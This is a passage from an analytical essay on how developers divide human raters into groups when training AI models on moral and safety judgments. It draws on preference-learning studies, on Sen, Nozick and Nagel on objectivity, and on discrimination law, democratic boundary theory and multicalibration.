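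Even if size explains the whole gap, a developer who keeps 15% of the answers still has to collect nearly seven times as many to end up with the same number. Dividing the raters into a few large groups would probably remove fewer answers, but these data have too few ratings per answer to try it. Each answer had about three raters and only 13% of participants were Black, so about two thirds of the answers probably had no Black rater.

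If consensus filtering is meant to remove local bias, a reduction in toxicity is also an odd test of it. A model could become much less toxic and still have picked up American and German internet users' prejudices about gender, and the study did not measure those prejudices.

### Different answers for different groups

Brodkey and colleagues let groups disagree and give each group answers that suit it. Each prompt has several possible answers, and each user would get a level of satisfaction between 0 and 1 from each answer. The developer sees only which of two answers a user prefers, not these levels. The model gives a user one of the answers at random, with probabilities that depend on which group or groups the user belongs to.

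They measure how well the model serves a group by its distortion:

distortion = (average satisfaction from the best fixed mix of answers for the group) / (average satisfaction from what the model gives the group).

A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would if everyone in it received the best single mix, and higher numbers are worse.

The guarantee holds simultaneously for every group on a list that the developer draws up before training. With high probability, no fixed mix of answers would be much more popular with a group, on average, than the answers the model already gives its members. This margin shrinks as the group supplies more comparisons, so small groups need a larger pool of users.

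Popularity is not the same as satisfaction, and getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how people choose. Brodkey and colleagues assume that the larger the difference in satisfaction between two answers, the more reliably a user picks the better one, with a number β for how reliable the choices are. With enough data, each group's distortion is then at most

(β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

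This is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 4. It grows without limit as choices become perfectly reliable, because a person who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is free to give it, distortion approaches 1.

The algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group. A woman over 45 who works from home gets a weighted blend of the mixes for women, for people over 45, for people who work from home and for users in general, and each choice she makes updates all four. Five overlapping groups can produce 32 combinations, and this method avoids training a separate model for each one.

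Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. In each run, they recorded the distortion for the worst-off group. It averaged 1.08 for their method and 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, an established method that learns one mix for everybody. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, which was better for the worst-off group than the single learned mix.

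In these runs, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case for which the theory has no guarantee. With β = 4, the figures were 1.09 and 1.27, so the advantage does not depend on people always choosing this way.

The groups were everyone plus five subgroups: people aged 45 and over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. Brodkey and colleagues say they chose the five by judgment, guided by the preferences of 375 respondents they had set aside. The first three subgroups had preferences that ran against those of the whole sample, while the other two had similar preferences to the whole sample. The researchers had also explored the data earlier, and call the study exploratory. Including groups with unusual tastes is a fair way to test the method, but it probably makes a single mix look worse than randomly chosen groups would.

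The guarantee does not extend to groups that nobody named. Suppose 90% of users are fully satisfied with answer A and not at all with B, while the other 10% are the reverse. If the developer names only one group, containing all users, a model that always gives A has a distortion of exactly 1 because no fixed mix does better on average, even though the 10% get nothing they want. If the developer names the 10% as a group, the model has to start giving them B.

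### One verdict for all groups or one for each

An invariance constraint treats the same 90% and 10% differently. If they are two groups of raters, everyone in one group prefers A to B and no one in the other does. A developer who requires the preference to hold across both groups therefore discards it, and the model learns nothing about which answer is better. Under Brodkey and colleagues' method, the model learns both preferences and applies each to the people who hold it.

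Adding groups also has a different effect in the two approaches. Under an invariance constraint, splitting groups further can only remove verdicts. In Brodkey and colleagues' approach, each added group adds a guarantee, and the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, unless the new group is very small. A developer who can't decide between religion and nation can therefore name both.

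For coffee preferences, treating groups separately avoids the problem of choosing a partition, because one person's roast doesn't affect anyone else. But moral verdicts often concern people other than the one who receives the answer. If one group of users believes that another should have fewer rights, its members may be most satisfied with a chatbot that agrees with them, and the distortion formula includes only their satisfaction. Separate treatment therefore preserves the local prejudices that the invariance proposal is supposed to remove.

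Following each group's majority also preserves local knowledge, but only for the people who already have it. In DICES-350, most Black raters but only a minority of white raters called the reply about a lynching tree unsafe. A model that followed the majority in each racial group would withhold the reply from Black users and show it to white users. An invariance constraint would discard the verdict for everyone, so neither approach lets white users benefit from what Black raters noticed.

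Separate treatment has a similar problem with facts. In a second study, Brodkey and colleagues used an AI model's ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of them false. The model gave the ratings while playing people of different ages, levels of education and tastes in writing. The false explanations were rarely anyone's favourite, but the method would have tended to give them to any group that had liked them best.

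### Who named the groups

A grouping can change the results even if nobody trains a model on it. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom talked to pairs of anonymous chatbots and said which they preferred. All three researchers work for Prolific, the platform that recruited the participants. The researchers divided the participants within each country by age, ethnicity and politics, which gave 22 overlapping groups.

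Age affected the rankings of HUMAINE's 28 chatbots most. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One chatbot came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Ali and colleagues' data, age affected only ratings of helpfulness, so a developer who relied on one study to decide how to group raters would miss what mattered in the other. HUMAINE also contains little about ethics. When participants compared two chatbots on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons were ties, perhaps because people chose their own topics and many conversations raised no moral question.

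The American ethnic categories are Hispanic, Asian, African American and white, and the British ones are Asian, Black, white and other. Petrova and colleagues weight their results to match each country's census, which is a practical reason to use categories that suit the country. But a Hispanic person in London has no group of their own, and it isn't obvious that Asian participants in the two countries belong in one group. Ali and colleagues instead use the same ethnic categories in the United States and Germany, while acknowledging that the countries differ.

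The choice of groups can decide whether a verdict holds. Suppose there are equal numbers of Asian raters from two countries, and 80% in one country and 40% in the other approve of something, while 60% of every other group approves. If the Asian raters form one group, approval is 60% in every group and the verdict holds. If they are split by country, the verdict fails because only 40% of one group approves.

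| Study | Groups | Who chose them | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | two groups of chatbot responses | an algorithm, after the researchers had fixed the number at two | labelling groups is costly, and good criteria are hard to find |
| Adragna and colleagues | sets of comments in which identity predicts toxicity to different degrees | the researchers | control over the strength of a link they considered spurious |
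| Ali and colleagues | raters by gender, politics and race | the researchers, after analysing the ratings | these attributes predicted ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness |
| Brodkey and colleagues, coffee | everyone and five subgroups | the researchers, by judgment | a mix of typical and unusual preferences |
| Brodkey and colleagues, sky | everyone and five subgroups | a fixed rule, applied to eight candidates from the researchers | mostly the groups least like the whole sample |
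| Petrova and colleagues | 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics in two countries | the researchers | a single ranking hides disagreement between groups |

Several of these researchers chose groups because the groups disagreed, or to find out whether they did. This suits a study of disagreement or separate treatment better than a search for shared verdicts. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm goes furthest in selecting for disagreement, because it searches for the division with the largest gap in reward.

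These comparisons can include only groups that someone thought to consider. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Petrova and colleagues divided their participants by religion. Every prompt in Ali and colleagues' study concerned gender, and some of the answers came from a chatbot told to believe in patriarchy, a subject on which devout and secular raters might well disagree.

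## Sen, Nozick and Nagel on whose viewpoints an objective judgment must survive

Most researchers who divided raters into groups said they chose the groups for cost, convenience or the disagreement they hoped to find. Philosophers have started instead from the concept of objectivity. If an objective judgment is one that survives a change of viewpoint, they have to say which viewpoints it must survive. Amartya Sen, Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel give three different answers, though none of them was writing about raters.

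### Judges from inside and outside the group

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) expands the argument of his 2002 paper "Open and Closed Impartiality". He uses "focal group" for the people on whose behalf a judgment is made. Impartiality is closed if those judging consult only members of the focal group, and open if they also consult people outside it. Consulting outsiders is sometimes necessary because the members may share a local prejudice.

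Sen's example of closed impartiality is John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which the members of a society choose principles for its basic institutions behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil hides their own interests and goals, so they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves. For open impartiality, Sen turns to Adam Smith, who asked people to examine their conduct as any fair and impartial spectator would, including one from a distant society. Smith's example was infanticide in ancient Athens. Even Plato and Aristotle supported the practice, and they did not know of societies that managed well without it.

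Sen gives outsiders a limited role. Insiders have a claim to be heard because they belong to the group, while outsiders deserve a hearing because they may have noticed something the insiders missed. Outsiders don't get a vote, and the insiders may dismiss what they say after considering it. He also doesn't expect everyone to agree about everything. People can agree to end famine or slavery while disagreeing about income tax.

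Sen wants the Athenians to hear that other societies do without infanticide, and then to reconsider. This is quite different from adding outsiders to an invariance constraint. Suppose 90% of Athenian raters and 10% of raters elsewhere call infanticide acceptable. If all the raters are Athenian, the verdict that it is acceptable probably holds across rich and poor, or young and old. Adding the foreign raters removes that verdict, but it also removes the verdict that infanticide is wrong, which has 10% support in Athens and 90% elsewhere. The model then has no verdict on infanticide.

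### Three charges against a closed group

The first charge, exclusionary neglect, is that a closed group ignores outsiders whose lives its decisions affect. Sen mentions trade and the occupation of Iraq in 2003. Americans could be perfectly fair to one another in deciding on the occupation and still leave out the Iraqis. A safety dataset like DIVE, whose raters all live in the United States or the United Kingdom, is open to the same charge if people elsewhere will see the images.

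Sen's charge of inclusionary incoherence is that a group's decisions can change who belongs to it, so there may be no fixed group to make them. In his example, institutions A would lead to a population of 5 million, and institutions B to the same 5 million people plus another million. If all 6 million take part in the original position and choose A, a million of the people who chose will never exist. If only the 5 million take part and choose B, a million people will live under institutions they had no part in choosing.

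Something similar can happen when developers train a chatbot on its users' feedback. Suppose 5 million people will use it whether or not it tells blasphemous jokes, and 55% of them want the jokes. Another million will use it only if it tells no such jokes. If the chatbot tells the jokes, it has 5 million users, most of whom want the jokes. If it doesn't, it has 6 million users, of whom 3.25 million, or 54%, are against the jokes. Each policy has majority support among the users it attracts, so asking the users can't settle which policy is right.

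The third charge, procedural parochialism, concerns prejudices that everyone in the group shares. The veil of ignorance stops people from favouring themselves, but it was not designed to remove a bias they share. Sen's extreme example is the Taliban's demand that only Islamic clerics committed to Sharia should try Osama bin Laden. The clerics might have shown him no personal favour, but none of them would have questioned the code they were applying.

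A shared bias can even look like an observation. Sen calls a belief "positionally objective" if anyone in the same position would form it. For example, the sun and the moon look the same size to everyone on Earth. In a society that gives women little chance to study science, everyone can correctly observe that few women are scientists, and both men and women may wrongly conclude that women are bad at science. A developer who divided raters in that society by gender would probably keep the conclusion, because both groups formed it from the same evidence. Raters from a society where many women are scientists could expose the mistake.

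*Feminism, Agency and Objectivity* (Dumitru, 2018) describes Sen's remedy as combining observations from different positions. It also discusses his example of rural Indian women who reported little sense that their health was worse than other people's. Sen attributes this partly to a lack of education and partly to their having accepted their situation. Including more members of a disadvantaged group may therefore not fix a rater pool, because people who are used to unfair treatment may not report it.

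### What can be said for Rawls

Sen does not call Rawls himself parochial, and he thinks much of Rawls's other work, including his account of how people test their convictions against each other, is open to ideas from anywhere. Rawls called the closed society a considerable abstraction, adopted to keep distracting details out of the main question. Sen replies that this assumes that foreign ideas and experiences are only distracting details.

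Rawls responds to the problem of neglect in *The Law of Peoples*, where representatives of different peoples meet in a second original position to settle relations between societies. Sen objects that many dealings across borders are not between peoples. A multinational corporation registers and pays tax wherever it suits the business, and an American feminist who wants to help women in Sudan may be acting as a woman or a feminist, not on behalf of the American nation. Thomas Pogge and others have instead proposed a single original position for the whole world. That would leave nobody out, but Sen doubts that a global contract is realistic and points out that the institutions chosen would also affect the size of the world's population.

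Rawls also called the original position a "device of representation". If its parties are only imaginary, as this suggests, then it doesn't matter who gets born, and the charge of incoherence fails. Sen answers that imaginary parties still have to represent somebody, and the set of people they represent still depends on what they choose. A defender of Rawls can reply to the charge of parochialism that people behind the veil can't impose their values because they don't know them. Sen answers that hiding people's values removes differences within a group but not between groups.

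Sen's charges also don't refute one reason for closure, which is that the people who must live under a society's institutions have a special claim to choose them, while outsiders don't have to live with the results of a bad choice. Sen accepts the members' claim. It justifies letting members decide, but not refusing to listen to outsiders. The argument applies better to a chatbot for a single country's courts or schools than to one that people use everywhere.

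Other scholars think Sen treats Rawls unfairly, and Bréban and Gilardone (2020) cite two examples in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*. Clare and Horn show that some of Sen's charges against Rawls do not hold. Ege, Igersheim and Le Chapelain say that Sen overlooks how far Rawls later moved from describing a perfectly just society towards comparing real alternatives.

Sen's own proposal has weaknesses too. Bréban and Gilardone point out that Smith's spectator is someone people imagine and consult in their minds, whereas Sen's spectators are real people who take part in public discussion. Real people have biases, and Shapiro objected in 2011 that Sen simply assumes that open discussion will make them more impartial and that they will change their beliefs without being pushed by self-interest or coercion. Bréban and Gilardone think Smith's account of sympathy could explain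 how this happens. Even if it does, most raters work alone and never hear each other's reasons, so a varied pool of raters provides outside views but not the discussion that is supposed to make those views useful.

### Many identities

Even after opening the group, we must decide how to divide the people inside it. Sen argues that everyone has many identities at once, including religion, language, race, gender, politics and profession, and that these cut across national borders. He writes that the world is "diversely divisive", and denies that division into nations has priority over other divisions.

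Part of Sen's evidence is that thinkers disagree about which division of humanity is fundamental. Rawls chose peoples or nations, while Samuel Huntington, in *The Clash of Civilizations*, chose civilisations. Sen takes this disagreement as a sign that no one division makes the others irrelevant. That doesn't follow, because one of the divisions could be the right one, but the disagreement does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a single division should override all others.

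Sen's view therefore counts against testing moral verdicts by nation alone, but he doesn't specify which other identities to include. Adding more identities to an invariance test would eventually leave only unanimous verdicts, but Sen never requires a judgment to satisfy every identity. A person can object as a woman, a worker or a Muslim, and the objection's weight depends on how good it is.

### Nozick's admissible transformations

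Nozick treats objectivity as a kind of invariance, which brings him closer than Sen to the training proposal. He presented the theory in *Invariance and objectivity* (1998), an address to the American Philosophical Association, and developed it in his book *Invariances* (2001). The philosopher Colin McGinn quotes the book's main claims in his review for The New York Review of Books. According to Nozick, people can get at an objective fact from different angles, they can agree on it, and it holds whatever anyone believes or wants. He explains these three features by a fourth, that the fact stays the same under certain transformations.

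Temperature is a simple case. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, so the doubling comes from the scale. The claim that the rise from 10 to 20 Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30 survives the change of scale, because both rises are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

Nozick's main example is relativity. Observers moving at different constant speeds measure different times and distances between the same two events. They agree, however, on

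interval = √(time² − distance²),

with time in seconds and distance in light-seconds. If one observer measures 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds, the interval is √(25 − 9) = 4. Another may measure 4 seconds and no distance at all, which also gives 4. For Nozick, the interval is more objective than the time or the distance.

McGinn objects that, on Nozick's theory, which facts are objective depends on the transformation chosen. Moving a bottle changes its position but not its shape, while denting it in place changes its shape but not its position. The theory seems to make the shape objective in the first case and the position in the second, yet both are plainly objective. McGinn also denies that depending on the observer's motion makes times and distances less objective, since anyone can measure them and nobody's wishes affect the result.

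Nozick can answer part of this because *Invariances* requires an objective truth to be invariant under all admissible transformations, and only those. But this answer depends on how we know which transformations are admissible. *Invariances and objectivity* (2002), on the mathematics and philosophy website Log24, compares Nozick's view with the mathematician Hermann Weyl's statement that "Objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms." An automorphism is a rearrangement that preserves all the relations in a structure. If the relations are distances, turning a square through 90 degrees is an automorphism. Doubling its size preserves the angles but not the distances, so whether that is admissible depends on which relations matter. In mathematics, we specify the structure first, and it determines which transformations are admissible.

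The theory is therefore circular if we decide what is objective, admit only the transformations that leave it unchanged, and then use those transformations to prove that it is objective. Physics avoids vicious circularity because physicists can prove their starting assumptions wrong. Nozick's physicist discovers which quantities are invariant, and relativity could have failed its experimental tests. Relativity also overturned the earlier belief that length and duration are the same for everyone.

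In ethics, it is harder to see what plays the part of the experiment. According to the University of Vermont's *Nozick on the genealogy of ethics*, a set of teaching notes on the book, Nozick thinks ethics arose to coordinate people's actions for their mutual benefit. He calls for the widest possible voluntary cooperation on those terms, and counts it as moral progress when more people share in the benefits. This suggests testing admissibility by whether ignoring a given difference between people helps them cooperate. The test is partly empirical, but what counts as a benefit is a moral question on which raters disagree.

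Derek Parfit asked why it matters that something is the function of ethics, since things like war and slavery have functions too. According to the Mises Institute, Nozick replies by pointing to properties that let ethical rules do their job well, above all their symmetry or invariance. But the argument is circular again if the function determines which transformations to admit and invariance under those transformations gives the function its authority.

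The invariance Nozick finds in ethics also differs from the one in the training proposal. His example is the Golden Rule, under which an act is right for one person only if it is right for any similar person in similar circumstances. This transformation swaps the people in the case, whereas dividing raters by nation swaps the people who judge it. Suppose raters in every nation say that a local landlord may refuse a foreign tenant but a foreign landlord may not refuse a local one. This double standard holds across nations but fails when the landlord and tenant trade places. A developer could look for such double standards without dividing the raters, but someone would still have to decide whether being foreign makes two people relevantly different.

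According to the University of Vermont notes, Nozick treats agreement between judges as how we find out that a judgment is objective, not as what makes it objective. Invariance makes that agreement possible. He claims less for ethics than for physics, arguing only that ethics and factual belief are similar enough to make it reasonable to hope for something like objectivity in ethics.

### Values that disappear from a distance

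Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, accepts that we often learn more by becoming more objective, which means stepping back to form a new view that includes our old view as part of what it describes. Physics did this with great success by leaving out how things look, feel and taste to humans. But experiences exist too, so a description of the world without them is incomplete. Nagel calls it false objectification to insist on a more detached account of something that can't be better understood that way. He uses the same term for the opposite error in ethics, in which people mistake their own tastes and prejudices for values that bind everyone.

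Nagel divides reasons into two kinds. An agent-neutral reason doesn't refer to the person who has it. If someone in the next hospital bed is in pain from burns, anybody has a reason to want the pain to stop. An agent-relative reason does refer to the person who has it. Someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether that person practises. Nagel counts both kinds as objective, because an outsider can understand the pianist's reason without sharing it. Outsiders may not be able to understand some values even in this way. Nagel admits that he can't see from outside what marathon runners see in running 26 miles.

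Acts that harm one person to help others are harder cases. Nagel imagines a driver whose passengers are badly hurt in a crash at night. The only person nearby with a car is a frightened woman who has locked herself in her bathroom, and the driver could probably make her give up the keys by twisting her grandchild's arm. From outside, a sore arm is a smaller evil than leaving the passengers without help, but to the driver, it would mean deliberately hurting a child, and twisting harder if it didn't hurt enough. Nagel thinks both views are essential to us and sees no natural way to reconcile them. Dividing raters into groups doesn't capture this conflict, because every rater reads about the driver as a spectator and none has to act.

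He also denies that disagreement between cultures shows there are no moral truths. People disagree about facts too, especially when the answer affects their interests, as they did over whether the Earth goes round the sun. Moral answers nearly always affect someone's interests, so we should expect wide disagreement even if some answers are correct. If that is right, a verdict that fails an invariance test may still be true.

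A committed utilitarian would reply that a reason nobody can endorse from an impartial standpoint is not a reason, and that the pianist should give up the ambition if the world would be no better for it. Nagel finds this possible but implausible, and thinks the only support for it is the wish to remove perspective from ethics. But he admits that a morality that leaves people plenty of room for their own projects may be a disguise for selfishness, and that it isn't always easy to tell when it is.

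Nagel associates objectivity with relying less on one's particular position, but Sen objects that a view from a definite position can also be objective. For example, parents may rightly give special weight to their own children's interests, while a public official who did so at work would be doing wrong. This is close to Nagel's idea of agent-relative reasons, so the two disagree less about ethics than about which views to call objective. Neither offers a method for telling which verdicts that depend on position should survive, though Nagel advises forming hypotheses about what reasons people have and judging which is most plausible.

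### Applied to nation, religion and ideology

None of the three discusses dividing raters, so the rest of this section applies their views to a question they did not consider.

If a developer divided raters by nation, Sen would probably approve of including people from many countries but object to making nationality the only test. He would also treat one nation's dissent as a reason to re-examine a verdict, whereas an invariance constraint would discard the verdict. Nozick's interest in wider cooperation gives some reason to prefer rules that people of different nations can accept. But a rule that every nation accepts could still contain a double standard about foreigners, so he would need the Golden Rule test as well. Nagel would expect nations to agree that severe pain is bad and to differ over values that belong to a particular way of life. The constraint would keep the verdict about pain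 and discard verdicts about those values, but he would not regard this as evidence that the discarded verdicts are false.

Nagel lists "don't eat pork" as an agent-relative reason, without saying whether it is a good one. Suppose 90% of Muslim raters and 10% of the others say that eating pork is wrong. The verdict fails because it doesn't hold in both groups. If the developer instead asks whether a practising Muslim has a reason not to eat pork, perhaps 90% of both groups will say yes. This claim passes, but it is about a Muslim's reasons rather than whether eating pork is wrong. Many believers would say that it leaves out the point, which is that God forbids pork. Rewording the question this way would let the rules of a caste system pass too, as reasons that members of a caste have.

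Sen's comments on the Taliban suggest that he would reject a panel drawn from one religion. His view of identity suggests that he also would not let a religion's majority speak for its dissenters. According to the University of Vermont notes, Nozick counts it as moral progress when a society stops making religious conformity compulsory. He would therefore probably be content for the morality that binds everyone to leave out a rule that only believers accept. But that conclusion comes from his view of what ethics is for, and a believer who thinks ethics is for obeying God has no reason to accept it.

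Sen counts being a libertarian, a conservative or a socialist among a person's identities, so he would want all of them heard. But raters from the left and right of a single country would not satisfy him, because they may share local prejudices. For Nozick, objective facts hold whatever people believe, but this does not imply that people of different ideologies will agree on them, so it does not support dividing raters by ideology. McGinn remarks that a giant redwood is taller than a blade of grass however much people differ. If there are moral facts of that kind, one ideology could be right about them and the others wrong.

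Nagel thinks a society needs a single set of political principles, acceptable from a standpoint outside any one person's, even though its members' values legitimately differ. He might therefore look for agreement on how to live with a dispute rather than on who is right. Liberals and conservatives who disagree about whether burning the flag is wrong might both accept that the law should leave it to each person's conscience. But some people on each side think the law should enforce morality, and they would reject leaving it to conscience.

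## Rules for choosing the groups, tested against the cases

Sen, Nozick and Nagel discuss what makes a judgment objective, but none of them gives a developer a rule for dividing raters into groups. Law, democratic theory and machine learning offer six such rules. If one of them worked without any prior moral judgment, the invariance proposal would keep its main attraction, which is that a developer could filter out bias without first deciding what is right.

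### The categories in discrimination law

A developer could divide raters by the traits that discrimination law forbids employers and others to hold against people. Legislators choose these traits in public and can lose their seats over the choice, whereas nobody holds a developer accountable for traits it picks in private. Many of the traits also identify groups whose opinions more powerful people used to ignore.

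The lists differ, however. In Great Britain, the *Equality Act 2010* protects nine characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. "Belief" includes philosophical belief, but political opinion is not on the list. In Northern Ireland, *The Fair Employment and Treatment (Northern Ireland) Order 1998* forbids discrimination on grounds of religious belief or political opinion. The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *What is discrimination on the ground of political belief?* describes this law as unique to Northern Ireland. In the United States, *Unlawful employment practices*, a section of the U.S. Code, lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin.

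A developer in Belfast would therefore divide raters by politics, but one in London would not. For the moral questionnaires, this choice would decide whether verdicts about loyalty and authority must hold across political groups, where they are most likely to fail. All these laws mention religion, so following any of them would have added religion to the crossed designs of DICES-350 and DIVE.

The law also names axes without saying how to divide people along them. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, an age group can be a single age or any range of ages, and a racial group can contain several distinct racial groups. DIVE merged East Asian and Middle Eastern participants, and that definition would probably allow either merging or separating them. The Act has required ministers since 2013 to make caste an aspect of race, but they had not done so by April 2026. Its section on discrimination because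 of two characteristics combined is still not in force. Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026) reports that the government promised stronger protection against dual discrimination but had not introduced a bill by May 2026. British law therefore gives little guidance on intersectional groups, even though some of the clearest differences in the safety ratings appeared among them.

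A larger problem is that these laws list traits to prevent unfair treatment, not because the traits distort moral judgment. An invariance constraint across religions discards any verdict that only one religion's members hold, even though the laws are meant to protect those members. A developer who uses the legal list has to assume that a trait that shouldn't affect whether someone is employed also shouldn't affect what a model learns about right and wrong.

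One category in the Northern Irish law depends on a moral judgment, because an opinion does not count as political if it includes approval of violence for political ends connected with Northern Ireland. Suppose 98% of raters who reject such violence, and 10% of those who accept it, say that a bombing was wrong. That verdict fails if the people who accept violence form a group, but it can pass if the developer follows the law and gives them no group. Few people would object to this exclusion, but the lawmakers had to condemn political violence before they could write the definition.

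### The people whom the decision affects

Democratic theorists have a different answer to whose opinion should count. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the principle's appeal to the idea that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives an example of what goes wrong when they can't. The US government wants to test a nuclear weapon either over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. In a referendum, American voters choose the border.

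The principle is one response to the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the group that decides. A democracy needs a set of voters before it can hold a vote, and choosing them by an earlier vote would require choosing the voters for that one too. Frederick Whelan drew attention to this in 1983 and called the problem "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory", as Song (2012) reports in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*.

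Saying that the affected people should vote doesn't immediately stop the regress. Song sets out an argument that Robert Goodin made in 2007:

1. Whom a decision affects depends on what the decision turns out to be.
2. What the decision turns out to be depends on who makes it.
3. Who makes it is what the principle was supposed to tell us.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question. This removes the circularity, but it gives virtually everyone in the world a vote on everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, and that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, its original purpose.

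This rule would have required the organisers of the peacebuilding dialogues to invite Israelis and Palestinians who reject negotiation as well as peacebuilders, because a ceasefire or the reconstruction of Gaza affects both groups equally. Some of the ten statements would probably then have fallen below 84% support on at least one side.

Some theorists limit the principle by giving people influence in proportion to their stake in the decision. In the case of the chatbot's reply about a lynching tree, Black raters arguably have more at stake than white raters. If the Black group's rate of "unsafe" ratings (70%) counted three times as much as the white group's (36%), the combined rate for the two groups would be (3 × 70 + 36) / 4 = 61.5%. But the gap between them would still be 34 points, so the verdict would still fail an invariance test. To give stakes any effect, the developer would have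 to replace invariance with a weighted vote.

Someone must also decide what counts as being affected. Arrhenius suggests defining it by people's interests, and accepts that we then can't tell how democratic an institution is without knowing what interests people have. Many believers would say that a devout person has an interest in strangers not mocking God, and many liberals would disagree. Their disagreement is a moral one. A rival principle instead gives a vote to everyone subject to the law. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that even the best version of this principle has serious difficulties, and that it might work better as part of the all-affected principle.

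Song rejects both principles as the main basis for drawing boundaries. She argues that democracy requires political equality, that equality depends on solidarity, and that a territorial state is the best place to secure them. Her argument applies less well to raters, who don't have to deliberate together or pay for one another's welfare. All these principles concern who should be in the pool, and a developer who has recruited the right people can still divide them into groups in many ways.

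### The division that best predicts disagreement

A developer could instead use the ratings to choose the groups. If people disagree most between religions, the developer would divide them by religion, and if they disagree most between age groups, by age. A verdict that holds across the largest disagreement has passed a hard test, and the developer doesn't have to guess beforehand which division will matter. For the safety ratings, this rule would have replaced race, age and gender with clusters of like-minded raters, because most of the disagreement is between those clusters.

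When nothing limits the search for groups, the division that violates invariance most removes any verdict with at least one dissenter, however foolish the dissent. Creager and colleagues show that, among cases to which a model assigns the same features, this division puts every approval in one group and every disapproval in the other. A developer can forbid this by keeping all of a rater's judgments in one group, but then the division that violates invariance most depends on which questions the raters answered, as it did for the three invented statements about shops, a parliament and a road.

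This rule also assumes that the deepest disagreements reflect prejudice, when they may instead separate people who have noticed a harm from people who haven't. The method of Creager and colleagues has a related limit, since it depends on a reference model that has learned the spurious feature. With moral verdicts, someone would have to say which feature is spurious.

### Every group that anyone can define

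Choosing groups at all may be a mistake, because the list can hide unfairness whether or not anyone intended it to. Kearns and colleagues use the term fairness gerrymandering for what happens when an algorithm looks fair to each group on a short list but is very unfair to some combination of them, as with a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. This also happens in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and colleagues in which common fairness methods often satisfied the test for single groups while substantially violating it for intersectional ones.

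The remedy is to require fairness for a very large class of groups. Kearns and colleagues train a classifier through a game between two algorithms. The Auditor searches for the group that the current classifier treats worst, the Learner adjusts the classifier, and they repeat. Finding that group can be computationally very hard in principle, but standard shortcuts worked in their experiment on crime data. The experiment covered every group that can be defined by whether a weighted sum of 18 attributes passes some threshold.

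*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar demand of predictions. A predictor is calibrated for a group if the true average is about 30% among members it assigns a 30% probability, and likewise for every other value. It is multicalibrated if it is calibrated for every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups. Verdict 3 from the invented example shows the difference. The figures are percentages of raters who approve.

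| | Nation 1, religious | Nation 1, secular | Nation 2, religious | Nation 2, secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual approval | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Prediction calibrated by nation and by religion | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Prediction also calibrated for all four cells | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Predicting 50% for everyone is exactly right on average for each nation and each religious group, but wrong by 30 points in every cell. Adding the four cells to the collection forces the predictor to correct these errors.

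More groups therefore make a multicalibrated predictor more accurate. At least one predictor always meets the requirement, because the true probabilities satisfy it for any collection of groups. An invariance constraint instead requires the groups to be equal. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use weather forecasts to explain why they prefer accuracy to another kind of equality between groups. A forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts are excellent, even though the chance of rain forecast for sunny days was 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. A predictor can give different numbers for different groups, but a developer who wants one verdict for everybody has to discard Verdict 3.

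Fewer verdicts pass as the number of groups grows. Suppose each of 1,000 raters has a 95% chance of approving a verdict, regardless of group. The verdict passes if at least 85% of each group approves.

| Number of groups | Raters in each | Chance that the verdict passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 20 | about 45% |
| 200 | 5 | practically zero |

In a group of five, one dissenter lowers approval to 80%. With 200 such groups, the test requires unanimity, because the verdict passes only if all 1,000 raters approve. A developer could ignore gaps that chance might explain, but would then often miss a small group's real objection.

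The rule would keep few verdicts in DIVE except the unanimous ones. In the peacebuilders' case, it would have given every subgroup the veto that Konya and colleagues wanted to avoid.

In practice, neither method protects every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain that covering every subpopulation would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. They cover only groups that are large enough and that a simple enough computation can identify, such as combinations of four attributes. Those limits are technical, but someone still has to choose which attributes to record.

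The rule also means something different when applied to moral verdicts instead of loans. A bank's customers need protection from the bank's errors, and protecting more of them seems plainly good. Raters do the judging, so "protecting" a group of them means letting its dissent remove a verdict. The members of a racist organisation are a definable group, so the rule would give them a veto over verdicts about racism. Giving them that veto assumes that every group's dissent deserves the same respect.

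### Groups with different biases and equal insight

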